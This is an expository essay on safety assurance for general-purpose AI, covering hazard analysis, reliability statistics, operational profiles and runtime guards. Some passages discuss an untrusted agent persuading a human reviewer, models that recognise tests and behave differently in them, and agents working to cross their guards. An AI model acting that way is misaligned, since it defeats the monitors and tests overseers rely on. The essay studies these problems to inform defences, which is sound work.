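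Some hazards arise from a combination of tasks. When the agent leaks the salary list through the shared folder, each of the two tasks involved looks harmless in its own row. To catch this, the team would have to review ordered pairs of tasks. Fifty tasks make 2,450 such pairs, and the team would then have to apply the guidewords to each one.

The guidewords also fit the agent's output less well. A signal from a floor sensor is late if it comes after the car has passed a certain point, so the team knows what "late" means. An email the agent drafts can be wrong in its facts, tone, recipient or legal effect, and no short set of words covers the ways prose can be wrong.

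The main obstacle might be unlisted tasks rather than the size of the analysis. Mylius expects that language models could do more of the analysis once analysts split it into small, clearly defined steps, although he cites other researchers who consider such uses experimental. A model might well get through 200,000 cells, but it can't review a cell for a task that nobody has named. The team can finish any list of tasks they write down, but they have no reason to believe that employees will stick to it.

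The system may also change. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that classical safety cases depend on evidence that "all hazards have been analysed". They consider this reasonable when engineers design a system to a precise specification. But the developers of a large model discover many of its capabilities only after training, and companies that build on it may not control when its supplier updates it. A hazard list for the office agent could therefore go out of date even if the employees never changed their habits.

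### What a specific function makes possible

Bloomfield and Rushby similarly argue that when an AI system performs a specific function, analysts can predict its hazards from that function and the environment in which it will run. For a general-purpose system, analysts would have to consider every function people might ask of it and every environment where they might use it.

Giving a system a specific function can also remove hazards. The paper's example is a medical advice system built on a large language model. It doesn't need to answer questions about chemical weapons or hacking, so its developers should prevent it from passing such questions to the underlying model. This removes a whole class of risks before anyone has analysed them individually.

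Bloomfield and Rushby admit that many hazards of AI, such as bias, emotional distress or extortion with a cloned voice, are unlike those of older systems, and that the standard methods may need replacing. But they think analysts can often foresee such hazards by imagining a bad or malicious person in the same job. One example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations. Within a day of its release, hostile users had taught it to produce racist abuse, and Microsoft shut it down. Bloomfield and Rushby say Microsoft should have anticipated this. Anyone who had pictured a naive new employee repeating whatever strangers told them would probably have seen the danger.

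This heuristic works best when the system's work resembles an existing human job. For medical advice, analysts can draw on a long record of mistakes by doctors and nurses, such as missed emergencies and dangerous drug combinations. An assistant that both drafts contracts and plans chemistry lessons has no single human counterpart. Analysts could imagine a bad lawyer and then a bad teacher, but they would need to know which professions to consider.

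*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) makes the same argument about foundation models, which are large models meant as components for many different products. It splits traditional safety engineering into eight steps. The first five, up to the validation of the safety requirements, are difficult for foundation models because the people who train them don't know what the products will be. The developers of each product therefore have to do this work. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the model's makers should ask which general claims about the model would help those developers most.

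Developers may choose a function that is easy to analyse instead of the one people will use. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, warn that assessors who want a manageable safety case may define a context narrower than the real deployment and so miss the dangers outside it. Patients will ask a medical adviser about a friend's overdose or a dog's tablets whether or not the developers listed these uses. The restriction to one function has to hold in practice, and stating it in the documentation doesn't ensure that.

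### STPA for an agent inside an AI company

Mylius tests STPA on a scenario from an earlier paper by Korbak and colleagues, which sketches a safety case for an AI agent that an AI company uses in its own research. The company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent, so it uses automated monitors, human reviewers and a team that can shut the agent down. Mylius lists 14 entities and maps the commands and feedback between them. He numbers the commands up to at least 24, so the four questions give at least 96 cells. He then works through one loss, the unauthorised loss of intellectual property, and one hazard, that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company. He finds many unsafe commands and traces four of them back to their possible causes.

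Some of these causes are technical, such as a safeguard that fails unnoticed because nothing confirms that it worked. Others concern people and organisations. Staff might put off a shutdown because of commercial pressure, or the security team might lack the authority to insist on one. The agent might persuade a reviewer to approve something they would otherwise have rejected. An FMEA of the software would probably miss the commercial pressure, since no component has failed.

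Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss. This is plausible, but he didn't test it, because no second group analysed the same scenario by brainstorming and the safety case he compares his results with wasn't meant to be exhaustive. He worked from a published sketch, and recommends repeating the exercise on a real system with information from its developers.

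He makes strong claims about completeness at the lower levels of the analysis. He thinks developers who build a safety case step by step from losses to hazards, commands and scenarios can gain confidence that it "has not missed any causal factors". But he assumes that someone has already produced the list of 18 hazards by threat modelling, the practice of working out who or what might cause harm and how. STPA then shows how each of those hazards could come about. Examining the commands more thoroughly may or may not reveal a hazard missing from the list.

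The study's setting is one company with known staff, known safeguards and a stated kind of work, which is far closer to the lift than to a chatbot with millions of users. The study suggests that analysts can apply an established method to a general-purpose model once somebody has fixed where and how it will run. To extend the same diagram to the public, analysts would have to include users whose commands and motives nobody knows.

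### Probabilistic risk assessment by sampling

In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident to estimate how likely and how severe it would be. In a nuclear plant, for example, they estimate the probability of each sequence that ends in damage to the reactor core. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt this method to general-purpose AI. They call it "impossible" to enumerate all the ways AI could cause harm, so they sample the hazards instead.

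A taxonomy with five levels guides the sampling. The top level has four categories: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, its means of acting on the world, and the areas of life where harm could occur. The upper three levels are meant to cover everything in outline. The lower two list groups of hazards and single hazards only as examples, and assessors must add their own. To find more, assessors take one feature of the system, suppose that it reaches its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what harm becomes possible. They also consider what the system might do badly and what harmful things it might do well.

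For each scenario they then estimate severity on a scale of six levels and likelihood on a scale of nine. They break the likelihood into steps, for example:

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

Multiplying values of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1 gives one in 1,000. If each of the three guesses could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true figure might be anywhere from about one in 27,000 to one in 37. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands for this reason. If assessors still disagree after comparing their reasoning, they use the highest well-argued estimate.

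A HAZOP team stops at the last cell, but here the assessors stop when they judge that they have sampled enough scenarios, and they record why. The sufficient number depends on the feature, the context and the information they have, so two careful teams could stop at different points. The summary then gives the highest risk level among the scenarios examined. Even with perfect estimates, this would be only a lower bound on the risk, because the assessors may have missed the worst scenario. They tend to choose high estimates, which raises the reported level but doesn't account for the scenarios they missed.

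Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee safety or fully deal with hazards that nobody has thought of. Experts from other high-risk fields who reviewed it liked how it breaks scenarios into steps and records assumptions. Their approval shows that the procedure makes sense to people who do such work, but not how many serious hazards an assessment would catch. The tool, a spreadsheet, was still in early user testing. Its records could still be useful because a later reader can see which scenarios the assessors considered and which they left out.

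### Starting from severe outcomes

A full list of hazards may not be necessary. There are far fewer ways for thousands of people to die than ways to use a general-purpose system, so analysts could list the catastrophes and work back from each one with a fault tree, without listing the system's functions. Mylius accepts a version of this. He thinks that if threat modelling has already identified hazards with very high potential for damage, safety work should concentrate on preventing those instead of aiming for full coverage. AI companies' safety frameworks follow this approach by setting capability thresholds for a few severe dangers.

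The approach has a good precedent in nuclear power. Core damage is one named outcome, and the routes to it affect a few quantities that instruments can measure. Bloomfield and Rushby describe protection envelopes for nuclear plants that limit pressure, temperature, neutron flux and coolant flow. If every dangerous operator mistake drives one of these quantities out of range, and the plant then shuts down, engineers don't need to know every mistake an operator could make. In the fault tree, having a quantity out of range is then a condition on every path to the top event.

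Some AI catastrophes may have such a condition. If every route to a certain weapon requires a material that only a few suppliers sell, controls on those suppliers would help regardless of which model someone used or what they asked it. This condition lies outside the AI system, and controlling it doesn't require a list of the system's uses.

For other outcomes, it is hard to write a list that is both complete and specific enough to analyze. Wisakanto and colleagues sort their scenarios into six kinds of systemic harm, including the breakdown of governance and the failure of critical infrastructure. Categories this broad might well cover nearly every catastrophe, but nobody could complete a fault tree for "breakdown of governance". Analysts can work through the causes of a narrow outcome, such as the agent sending sensitive data outside the company, but they then need many such outcomes. Mylius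 starts with 18 for one deployment in one company.

The branches of the tree also depend on how the system is used. Suppose the named outcome is a long power cut across a region. Analysts who think of attackers will add a branch for hacking. If engineers at the grid operator have started using a chatbot to draft switching instructions, the tree also needs a branch in which the chatbot makes an ordinary mistake and a tired engineer approves it. The analysts can include that branch only if they know that grid engineers use chatbots this way, so they still have to list functions.

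Some harms never make the list because no single event is severe. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise the commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit for focusing narrowly on existential risks from malicious users of future systems. They point to unemployment, worse work by people who rely on mediocre systems, and growing mistrust of institutions, which could undo decades of progress without any malicious user. An analyst could add "mistrust of institutions" to the list of outcomes, but its causes would be millions of small errors in ordinary uses, and a tree is least useful for analysing causes of that kind.

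If developers start from severe outcomes, they can make the smaller claim that certain named catastrophes are unlikely, without a complete list of the system's functions. They can support that claim where they find a condition that must hold for the catastrophe to happen, and can control that condition whatever the system is used for. A hospital that wants to know whether the same system will mix up two patients' prescriptions would still need to analyze its own wards.

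## Failure rates hold only for the conditions that were sampled

A hospital that has listed mixed-up prescriptions as a hazard still has to find out how often they would happen. The obvious way is to run the system many times and count the failures. This would take too long for the most dangerous systems. It can work when the target failure rate is less demanding, but the measured rate describes the situations the testers sampled and can be badly wrong for others.

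### One failure in a billion hours

In commercial aviation, a catastrophic failure is one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Such failures must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operational life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby turn this into a rate. All the aircraft of a modern type together make between 10^8 and 10^9 flights, which last about 90 minutes on average. That is between 150 million and 1.5 billion hours in the air, so the rate has to be about 10^-9 per hour or lower. (At exactly that rate, a type at the top of the range would still have one or two catastrophes.)

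To see how much testing this takes, suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its demands, independently each time. The chance that it passes N tests in a row is (1 − p)^N. Testers who want 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p need enough tests that a system with rate p would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^N ≤ 0.05, so N ≈ 3/p

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the results for the levels in IEC 61508.

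To support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands at 99% confidence, the formula requires a manageable 4,600 tests. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that the computer-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station went through 5,000 simulated demands to support such a claim. For a target of 10^-9 failures per hour, the formula requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut that to about 340 years.

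Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways around this and found none. One method they considered was to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. They tried it on data from an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

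Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about once in ten billion hours. But if joint failures happen once in ten million hours, testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably never see one. Independence is also doubtful. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

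In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that combining several kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but not claims as strong as some real systems need. Later writers often credited them with a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny having set one and say the limit depends on the system and on how much testing people can pay for. Faster computers have made more testing affordable since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini think the larger doubts are now whether the simulated environment is right and whether the testers would notice a wrong answer.

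### What analysis of the design adds

Regulators do certify aircraft, because they don't rely on testing alone. Developers examine the design and how it was built until they have good reason to think it contains few or no faults. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that confidence with test results.

Suppose assessors are 95% sure that some software has no dangerous fault, and it then runs for 10,000 hours without failing. They want to know how likely it is to survive the next 100,000 hours. It will survive if it has no such fault. Otherwise, its chance of surviving depends on how often the fault causes a failure, which they don't know. Ordinary Bayesian inference would require them to choose a probability distribution for that frequency. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a conservative version, in which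 they consider every distribution that fits their evidence, update each on the test results, and use the lowest resulting probability of survival.

In this example, the worst case is a fault that causes a failure about once in 40,000 hours, which is rare enough for the tests to miss but frequent enough to show up in the next 100,000 hours. Even then, the chance of no failure in those 100,000 hours is 96%. Without any prior confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb gives only a 50% chance of running another 10,000 hours without a failure.

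Most of that 96% comes from the 95% the assessors started with, so the method depends on how good their reasons for that number are. Littlewood and Strigini complain that these reasons are weaker than they should be. People who use IEC 61508 don't agree on what a developer may claim about reliability after following the practices for a given level, and nobody systematically records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

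Bootstrapping further reduces the testing needed. An aircraft type needs assurance for a billion hours over its lifetime, but in its first year only a few aircraft fly, for perhaps 100,000 hours in total. Bloomfield and Rushby say that strong prior confidence and 10,000 hours of tests are enough for that year. If the year passes without failures, it supports a second year with a larger fleet, and so on. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes the same argument in six-month steps. It notes that about 1,000 test flights might precede certification, whereas the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights.

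Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of automated vehicles, objects to bootstrapping from tests and experience alone, and points out that early passengers bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the estimated risk is higher at the start, but consider this ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the first day. That depends on having justified confidence before anyone flies.

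These calculations can go wrong if the tests are too similar. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to seriously misplaced confidence. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), assessors with weak prior evidence may even have to lower their confidence as successful tests accumulate, presumably because they would also see a long run without failures if the tests kept repeating each other.

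All of these methods also assume that the future will be like the past. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, illustrate the danger with a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020. They conclude that statistical methods generally give overoptimistic failure rates for software. The example could also support the narrower conclusion that the tests sampled almost four years but no leap day.

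### The same code under a different profile

Take the lift from earlier sections and divide its trips into two classes. On mains power (class A), the software fails once in ten million trips. On emergency power (class B), it fails once in 1,000. In a city with reliable electricity, 99.9% of trips are in class A and 0.1% in class B, so the overall failure rate is

0.999 × 10^-7 + 0.001 × 10^-3 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-6

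The owner then installs the same lift in a city with frequent power cuts, where 10% of trips are on emergency power:

0.9 × 10^-7 + 0.1 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-4

The failure rate is now about 90 times higher, although the code is the same. At 1,000 trips a day, the lift goes from failing once every two and a half years to once every ten days.

There is a general limit to how much worse things can get. Let π be the share of each class in the old profile and π' its share in the new one. If the failure rate within each class stays the same, the new overall rate p' satisfies

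p' ≤ p × max(π'/π)

where the maximum is over all classes. The reason is simple. Each class contributes its share times its own failure rate, so if no share grows by more than a factor of 100, no contribution does either, and neither does their sum. For the lift, the largest ratio is 0.1/0.001 = 100, and the bound is 1.1 × 10^-4, slightly above the true figure. The owner can calculate it without knowing how often the lift fails in either class.

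Suppose the new city has earthquakes and the old one had none. Then π is zero for trips during an earthquake, so the ratio is infinite and the bound places no limit on the new city's failure rate. The old record would be the same even if 1% of trips in the new city took place during earthquakes and every one of those trips failed.

Bishop and Povyakalo show that the same factor applies, as a conservative approximation, to a bound derived from tests. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes, which gives 95% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000. Only six of the tests were in the rarest class. If that class makes up 10.2% of real use instead of 0.2%, the bound rises by a factor of 51, or about 40 by an exact calculation. Testers can guard against this with relatively few extra tests. With 300 more in the rare class, the bound only about doubles, and with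 300 more in every class it doesn't rise at all, provided no share grows by more than ten percentage points.

If the testers know nothing about the shares, the formula requires as many tests for each class as if it were the only one. That means 15,000 tests for five classes, and 150,000 for the office agent with 50 listed tasks. Running that many tests is feasible, but any task missing from the list is still untested. A class's failure rate can also change when conditions within the class change, so a class as broad as "drafting emails" gives little protection.

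Bishop (2002) suggests in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* that classes can be parts of the program instead of situations. In one of his examples, a program has two branches of equal length. If 99% of test runs take one branch and real use divides evenly between them, the bound rises by a factor of 17. If the tests divide evenly, the bound doesn't rise, whichever branch people use. This result assumes that each fault sits in one stretch of code and causes failures in proportion to how often that stretch runs. Loops and shared subroutines make perfectly balanced testing unlikely in real programs. It is hard to see how to apply the idea to a language model, because its behaviour depends on learned numbers spread throughout the network, with no separate branch for each kind of request.

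### "Proven in use"

Companies often want to reuse software in a safety-critical system because it has worked well elsewhere. Engineers call such software "proven in use". Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical case, in which a client wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million hours without a relevant failure. The formula requires only 30 million failure-free hours for 95% confidence.

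They reject the claim because the formula needs independent runs drawn from the same distribution as future use. One run of an operating system lasts from start-up to shut-down, and everything it receives in between, including the timing, counts as a single input. Such a sequence will almost never occur twice, so they don't see how the client could show that future inputs will follow the distribution in the logs. The claim is more plausible for a reactor protection system that returns to the same initial state after each demand.

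Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the old and new input distributions must be identical, and they give the example of a hidden maintenance mode. In some critical software, a particular combination of inputs gives technicians access to internal data, and the software doesn't do its normal job while it is in this mode. The logs contain no such episodes because nobody thought maintenance was relevant. If the new application occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail each time, even though the rest of its inputs match the old ones.

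In terms of the bound, the maintenance inputs are a class that the old use never sampled. The bound doesn't require identical distributions when engineers know the classes and only the shares have changed. But a client who has only logs usually can't tell whether a new class will appear. The inertial reference software that failed on Ariane 5 had worked well for years on Ariane 4.

Sometimes the sample lacks variation in something that nobody regards as an input. Ladkin and Littlewood report a case in which a developer assured assessors that some software didn't depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

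Assessors can give partial credit for old evidence if they state how the old and new contexts are related. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example for automated vehicles. The assessors have 90% confidence in an assumption that links the two contexts, partly because the new one contains fewer adverse situations. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new context, their confidence in the safety claim is 84%. Adding 1,000 from the old context raises it to 90%. Further old evidence adds almost nothing because the assumption then limits their confidence.

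Standards differ on how far to trust such arguments. IEC 61508 includes guidance on statistical evaluation from operating experience, while DO-178C warns against assigning failure rates to software based on its level. Daniels and Tudor report strong industry pressure to accept off-the-shelf and open-source software in aircraft because of its service history. They also hold that a reliability claim applies only to the version tested, running on the hardware used in the test.

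### Billions of requests to a general-purpose model

Operators of general-purpose AI have far more trials than an aircraft manufacturer. If a model answered a billion requests in a day without a failure, the formula would support a failure rate below three in a billion, and Butler and Finelli's problem with testing time would no longer apply.

No current model has a record like that, but the volume of answers is still useful for measuring common failures. If reviewers check a random million answers and find 300 serious errors, they know the error rate is 0.03%, give or take about a tenth of that figure. A company can track this rate weekly and act when it rises. The evidence about rare and severe failures is much weaker than the volume suggests.

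The profile keeps changing. Suppose one request in a million concerns the dose of a particular drug, and a chain of clinics then adopts the model and raises this share to one in 1,000. The largest ratio of new to old share is then at least 1,000. Connecting the model to a payment system creates new kinds of requests, for which the bound provides no guarantee. Even conventional software has this problem. Wohlin notes in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing* that a certified reliability no longer applies once the supplier adds services or users change their behaviour.

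Users also adapt to the model. Some of this reduces failures, because people stop asking for things the model does badly. But people may also give it harder and more important work after a few months of good results. Attackers look for requests that make it fail and share the ones that work. A kind of request that was one in a billion can then become common within days, so the kinds of requests most likely to fail may also be the ones that increase most in frequency.

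Developers replace models every few months or faster, and after each replacement they must start accumulating operating experience again unless they can argue that the new model is no worse in every relevant respect. At a billion requests a day, they soon match the old model's number of requests, but not its time in operation. Daniels and Tudor observe that running a million copies for an hour doesn't show that one copy will run for days. A day of heavy use also can't reveal a harm that builds up over months, such as staff gradually ceasing to check the drafts.

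Many failures also go unrecognised. Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect detection, which is realistic for a reactor protection system because every simulated emergency should lead to a shutdown and testers can easily see whether it did. When a model misstates a clause in a contract, the user may never find out. If people notice only a fraction d of failures, then N requests without a reported failure support a bound of 3/(N × d), not 3/N. With d at 1%, the bound is 100 times weaker, and if nobody knows d, there is no bound. Detection is also likely to be worst for subtle errors, which are the ones users act on.

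Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't help much either, since it starts from a justified belief that the system may have no dangerous faults. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the understanding needed to justify that belief infeasible for AI at present. A developer can still release a model in stages and learn from each stage, but Koopman criticises this kind of bootstrapping because it relies only on tests and experience.

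### Tests that a model can recognise

Testers normally assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in real use. This is true of a lift controller if it gets the same signals in both, but it was not true of Volkswagen's diesel cars. Until regulators exposed the practice in 2015, software in the cars detected the official emissions test and ran the full emission controls only during it. Repeating the test, however many times, would not have shown a laboratory what the cars emitted on the road.

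Since 2025, developers and outside evaluators have reported that several leading language models often make a similar distinction between tests and ordinary use, though nobody programmed them to. Some models write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. In some experiments, models behaved badly more often when researchers suppressed the internal signs of this recognition. The effects vary a lot between models and tests, and it is unclear how much they distort any particular safety result.

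Statistically, this is another class with no samples. Suppose some requests look like tests to the model and others don't, and the testers produce only the first kind. Then π is zero for most of real use, and running more tests of the same sort doesn't change that. The argument applies whenever the model's behaviour varies with some feature that tests have and real requests lack, such as an implausibly tidy scenario, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

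Testers can reduce the problem by replaying real requests. This works fairly well for single questions, but an agent that sends emails and moves money needs a simulated mail server and a simulated bank, and it may recognize these as a test. Testers can also sample from actual use, but then they find some failures only after those failures have done harm.

### "Bounding the Black Box"

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl propose certifying AI systems by sampling. A public authority first fixes an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a domain of variations, ε, within which the system's output must remain correct. The developer then uses two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than δ.

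Their example is a camera system that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian. The developer takes a photograph that the network classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, with glare, simulated scratches on the lens or sensor noise. For each copy, RoMA records the highest score the network gives any wrong answer. It then tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), applying a mathematical transformation if necessary. If they do, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score highest, even if none did in the sample. gRoMA averages the results over many photographs and adds a safety margin.

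RoMA can use few samples because it assumes a normal distribution, but that assumption is least reliable in the far tail, where the example most depends on it. Levy and Perl adopt the aircraft target of 10^-9, which corresponds to six standard deviations from the mean. A few thousand samples rarely reach four, so a test of fit provides very little evidence about the tail near six. Daniels and Tudor give a similar warning about finance, where models based on the normal distribution underestimated the chance that many borrowers would default at once.

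Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates came within 1% of exact calculations on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks. For language models with random typing errors in the input, the scores often failed the normality test, so the formal guarantee did not apply. The estimates were still close, such as 94.44% against a true value of 94.61%, but that error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than a failure rate of 10^-9. The evidence supports using the method for failure rates of a few percent, but does not show whether it works for rates of a few in a billion.

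The safety margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. To keep the margin below 10^-9 at 99% confidence, gRoMA would need about 2 × 10^18 photographs, which would take over 70,000 years at a million a second. Levy and Perl acknowledge that these bounds are "notoriously conservative", and far fewer photographs would be enough with a better inequality. Their target is also per hour, while the estimate is per image. At ten images a second, 10^-9 per hour means about 3 × 10^-14 per image. The sample contains only photographs that the network classifies correctly, so the result also leaves out pedestrians that the network misses in ordinary conditions.

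The proposal also needs a distribution of situations. Levy and Perl weight each kind of disturbance by how often the car will encounter it, and these weights form an operational profile. They say the certified rate becomes invalid if real conditions shift materially, and that the system needs a new certificate after a major update or a change of domain. For a braking camera, engineers can measure how often drivers face low sun and revise the weights. A regulator could also use the two-stage procedure with a less ambitious target. A benefit would be that someone would have to state publicly which failure rate is acceptable and under which conditions.

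The authority has much less basis for defining ε for a general-purpose model. It could define ε as changes of wording around a set of known requests, but the certificate would then cover only rephrasings of those requests, not requests for new tasks. If the scores don't fit the bell curve, Levy and Perl allow the developer to narrow ε until they do and to mark the rest as uncertified, but users will send requests from the uncertified part as well. Levy and Perl list the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem. Even for the car, they pair the certificate with a monitor that starts a fallback manoeuvre when conditions leave the certified domain.

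## Keeping a system inside its limits while it runs

While the car is moving, a monitor like the one Levy and Perl add to their certificate must detect that a limit is near, take control away from the main system, and bring the car to a safe state. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this approach as checking safety properties in the circumstances a system actually meets, instead of showing in advance that they hold in all circumstances. The approach is attractive for AI because engineers can analyse a small monitor much more thoroughly than a large neural network. But the monitor adds complexity and can itself cause accidents, for instance by braking hard in front of a lorry.

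### Control, limitation and shutdown

Nuclear plants usually have three layers of protection. The operational control system runs the plant efficiently from day to day. If the plant drifts towards the edge of its safe range, a limitation system brings it back without shutting it down. If a safety parameter such as pressure or temperature goes out of range anyway, a shutdown system stops the reactor.

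Engineers build all three carefully, but the safety claim rests on the shutdown system alone. The limitation system is useful because emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive. Suppose the plant drifts towards a limit ten times a year and the limitation system corrects nine of those drifts. The shutdown system then acts once a year instead of ten times. If it fails on one demand in 1,000, the plant will have an uncontrolled excursion about once in 1,000 years instead of once in 100. This assumes that the drifts the limitation system fails to correct aren't also the hardest for the shutdown system to handle.

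A reactor has to be kept safe even after it shuts down. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down after the earthquake as designed, but their fuel kept producing heat, and the tsunami knocked out the power needed to cool the fuel.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software without making the system's safety depend on it. A Simplex system has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a switch between them. The complex controller is normally in charge. The switch repeatedly checks whether the simple controller could recover from the system's present state, and hands over control before the system reaches a state where recovery is no longer possible.

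Suppose the system balances a pole on a moving cart, and the simple controller can recover from any lean of up to 10 degrees. If the complex controller could tip the pole by another 2 degrees before the next check, the switch has to hand control to the simple controller at 8 degrees. Engineers need a simple controller that works, a correct switch and a reliable measurement of the lean, but they don't need to know why the complex controller went wrong. Sha later cited the Boeing 777 as an example, since its sophisticated flight controller had a simpler backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

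Littlewood and Rushby have worked out how much a simple guard can add. Let p be the probability that the main system creates a dangerous situation on a given demand, and q the probability that the guard contains any fault at all. An accident requires both, so its probability is at most

p × q

If p is one in 10,000 and q is one in 1,000, their product is one in ten million. When three versions of a program vote, testers can't show that the versions fail independently. Multiplying p by q doesn't require this, because whether the guard has a fault doesn't depend on which demand comes next. But assessors can only justify a low q if the guard is simple enough to analyse completely.

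### A guard that brakes

Suppose an automated car uses learned software to see and steer, and has a separate guard consisting of a radar and an emergency brake. The radar reliably detects obstacles up to 40 m ahead. The brake responds after 0.5 s and then slows the car by 7 m/s every second. At a speed of v, the car covers 0.5v metres during the delay and v²/(2 × 7) metres while braking, so the guard can guarantee a stop only if

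0.5v + v²/14 ≤ 40

This holds up to about 20 m/s, or 73 km/h. At 30 m/s the car would need 79 m to stop, and it would hit a stationary obstacle at about 23 m/s.

The guard therefore sets the envelope, and on a dry road the guarantee ends at about 20 m/s, however well the learned software drives. On a wet road, where the brakes might provide only 4 m/s², it ends at 16 m/s. Doubling the radar's range to 80 m raises the dry limit only to about 30 m/s, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, think engineers could provide strong assurance for an emergency brake within a domain such as "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph". Covering speeds up to 80 mph with the same delay and dry-road braking would require almost 110 m of reliable sensing.

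The guarantee also assumes that obstacles in the environment stand still and are in view from 40 m away. A car travelling at 15 m/s needs about 24 m to stop, so it could not stop in time if a child stepped out 10 m ahead.

### Micro-ODDs

Emergency braking deals with only one kind of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which current emergency brakes gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against sideways collisions at junctions.

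Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose dividing the car's operational design domain into "micro-ODDs", each with its own guard. In dense traffic, the guard could be a forward radar with an emergency brake. On a highway, it could use cameras and conventional image processing to look further ahead and reduce speed early. Running every guard at once might cause too many false alarms, so a selector recognises the current micro-ODD and activates the right guard. The selector may need machine learning, but Bloomfield and Rushby think its task is simple enough that engineers might be able to assure it.

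They also recommend a middle layer like the one in a nuclear plant. In their example, the main system detects an object ahead, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency guard detects only an obstruction and will brake hard at the last moment. A separate safety system, which also uses AI, could have changed lanes earlier as a precaution. Engineers can't provide strong assurance for this layer, but they don't have to, because it only has to make emergency stops rarer.

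Any guard needs trustworthy information about the world. If it checks the main system's steering against the main system's own picture of the road, it will approve a path that hits a pedestrian the main system missed. The problem is much easier for an uncrewed aircraft that has to stay inside a block of airspace, because an ordinary navigation system can measure its position and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. Designers can sometimes change the system's task so that a guard this simple is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own isolated track, so that it doesn't need sophisticated AI to perceive other traffic.

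### Three conditions for enforcement

The guards described so far depend on three conditions:

- Engineers can measure the boundary, as a pressure, a position or a distance.
- The system can reach a safe state before it does harm.
- The system doesn't itself work to cross the boundary. Reactor pressure may rise, but steam doesn't search for faults in the shutdown software.

A general-purpose agent can fail all three. The office agent, for example, must not disclose information to anyone who isn't entitled to it. Engineers can't measure entitlement directly, only related quantities such as the recipient's address, the size of an attachment or the tool the agent is calling. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a guard can't recognise an error unless someone has defined the safety requirement well. They think developers can guard general-purpose models only weakly, for very general properties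 such as ethics, law and reputation. A second language model used as the guard can judge many more kinds of action, but it is about as hard to assure as the agent.

Halting an agent is easy and often prevents further harm, but it can't recall an email already sent, and stopping halfway through moving a company's accounts may leave them unusable. An automated car can pull over, but an agent may have no similarly safe way to stop. An agent's equivalent of braking distance is what it can do before somebody stops it. If it acts every two seconds and a person needs half an hour to respond, it can take 900 actions in that time. A guard that checks every action before it takes effect avoids this delay, but it only helps when an action looks harmful by itself, and copying a salary list into a shared folder might not.

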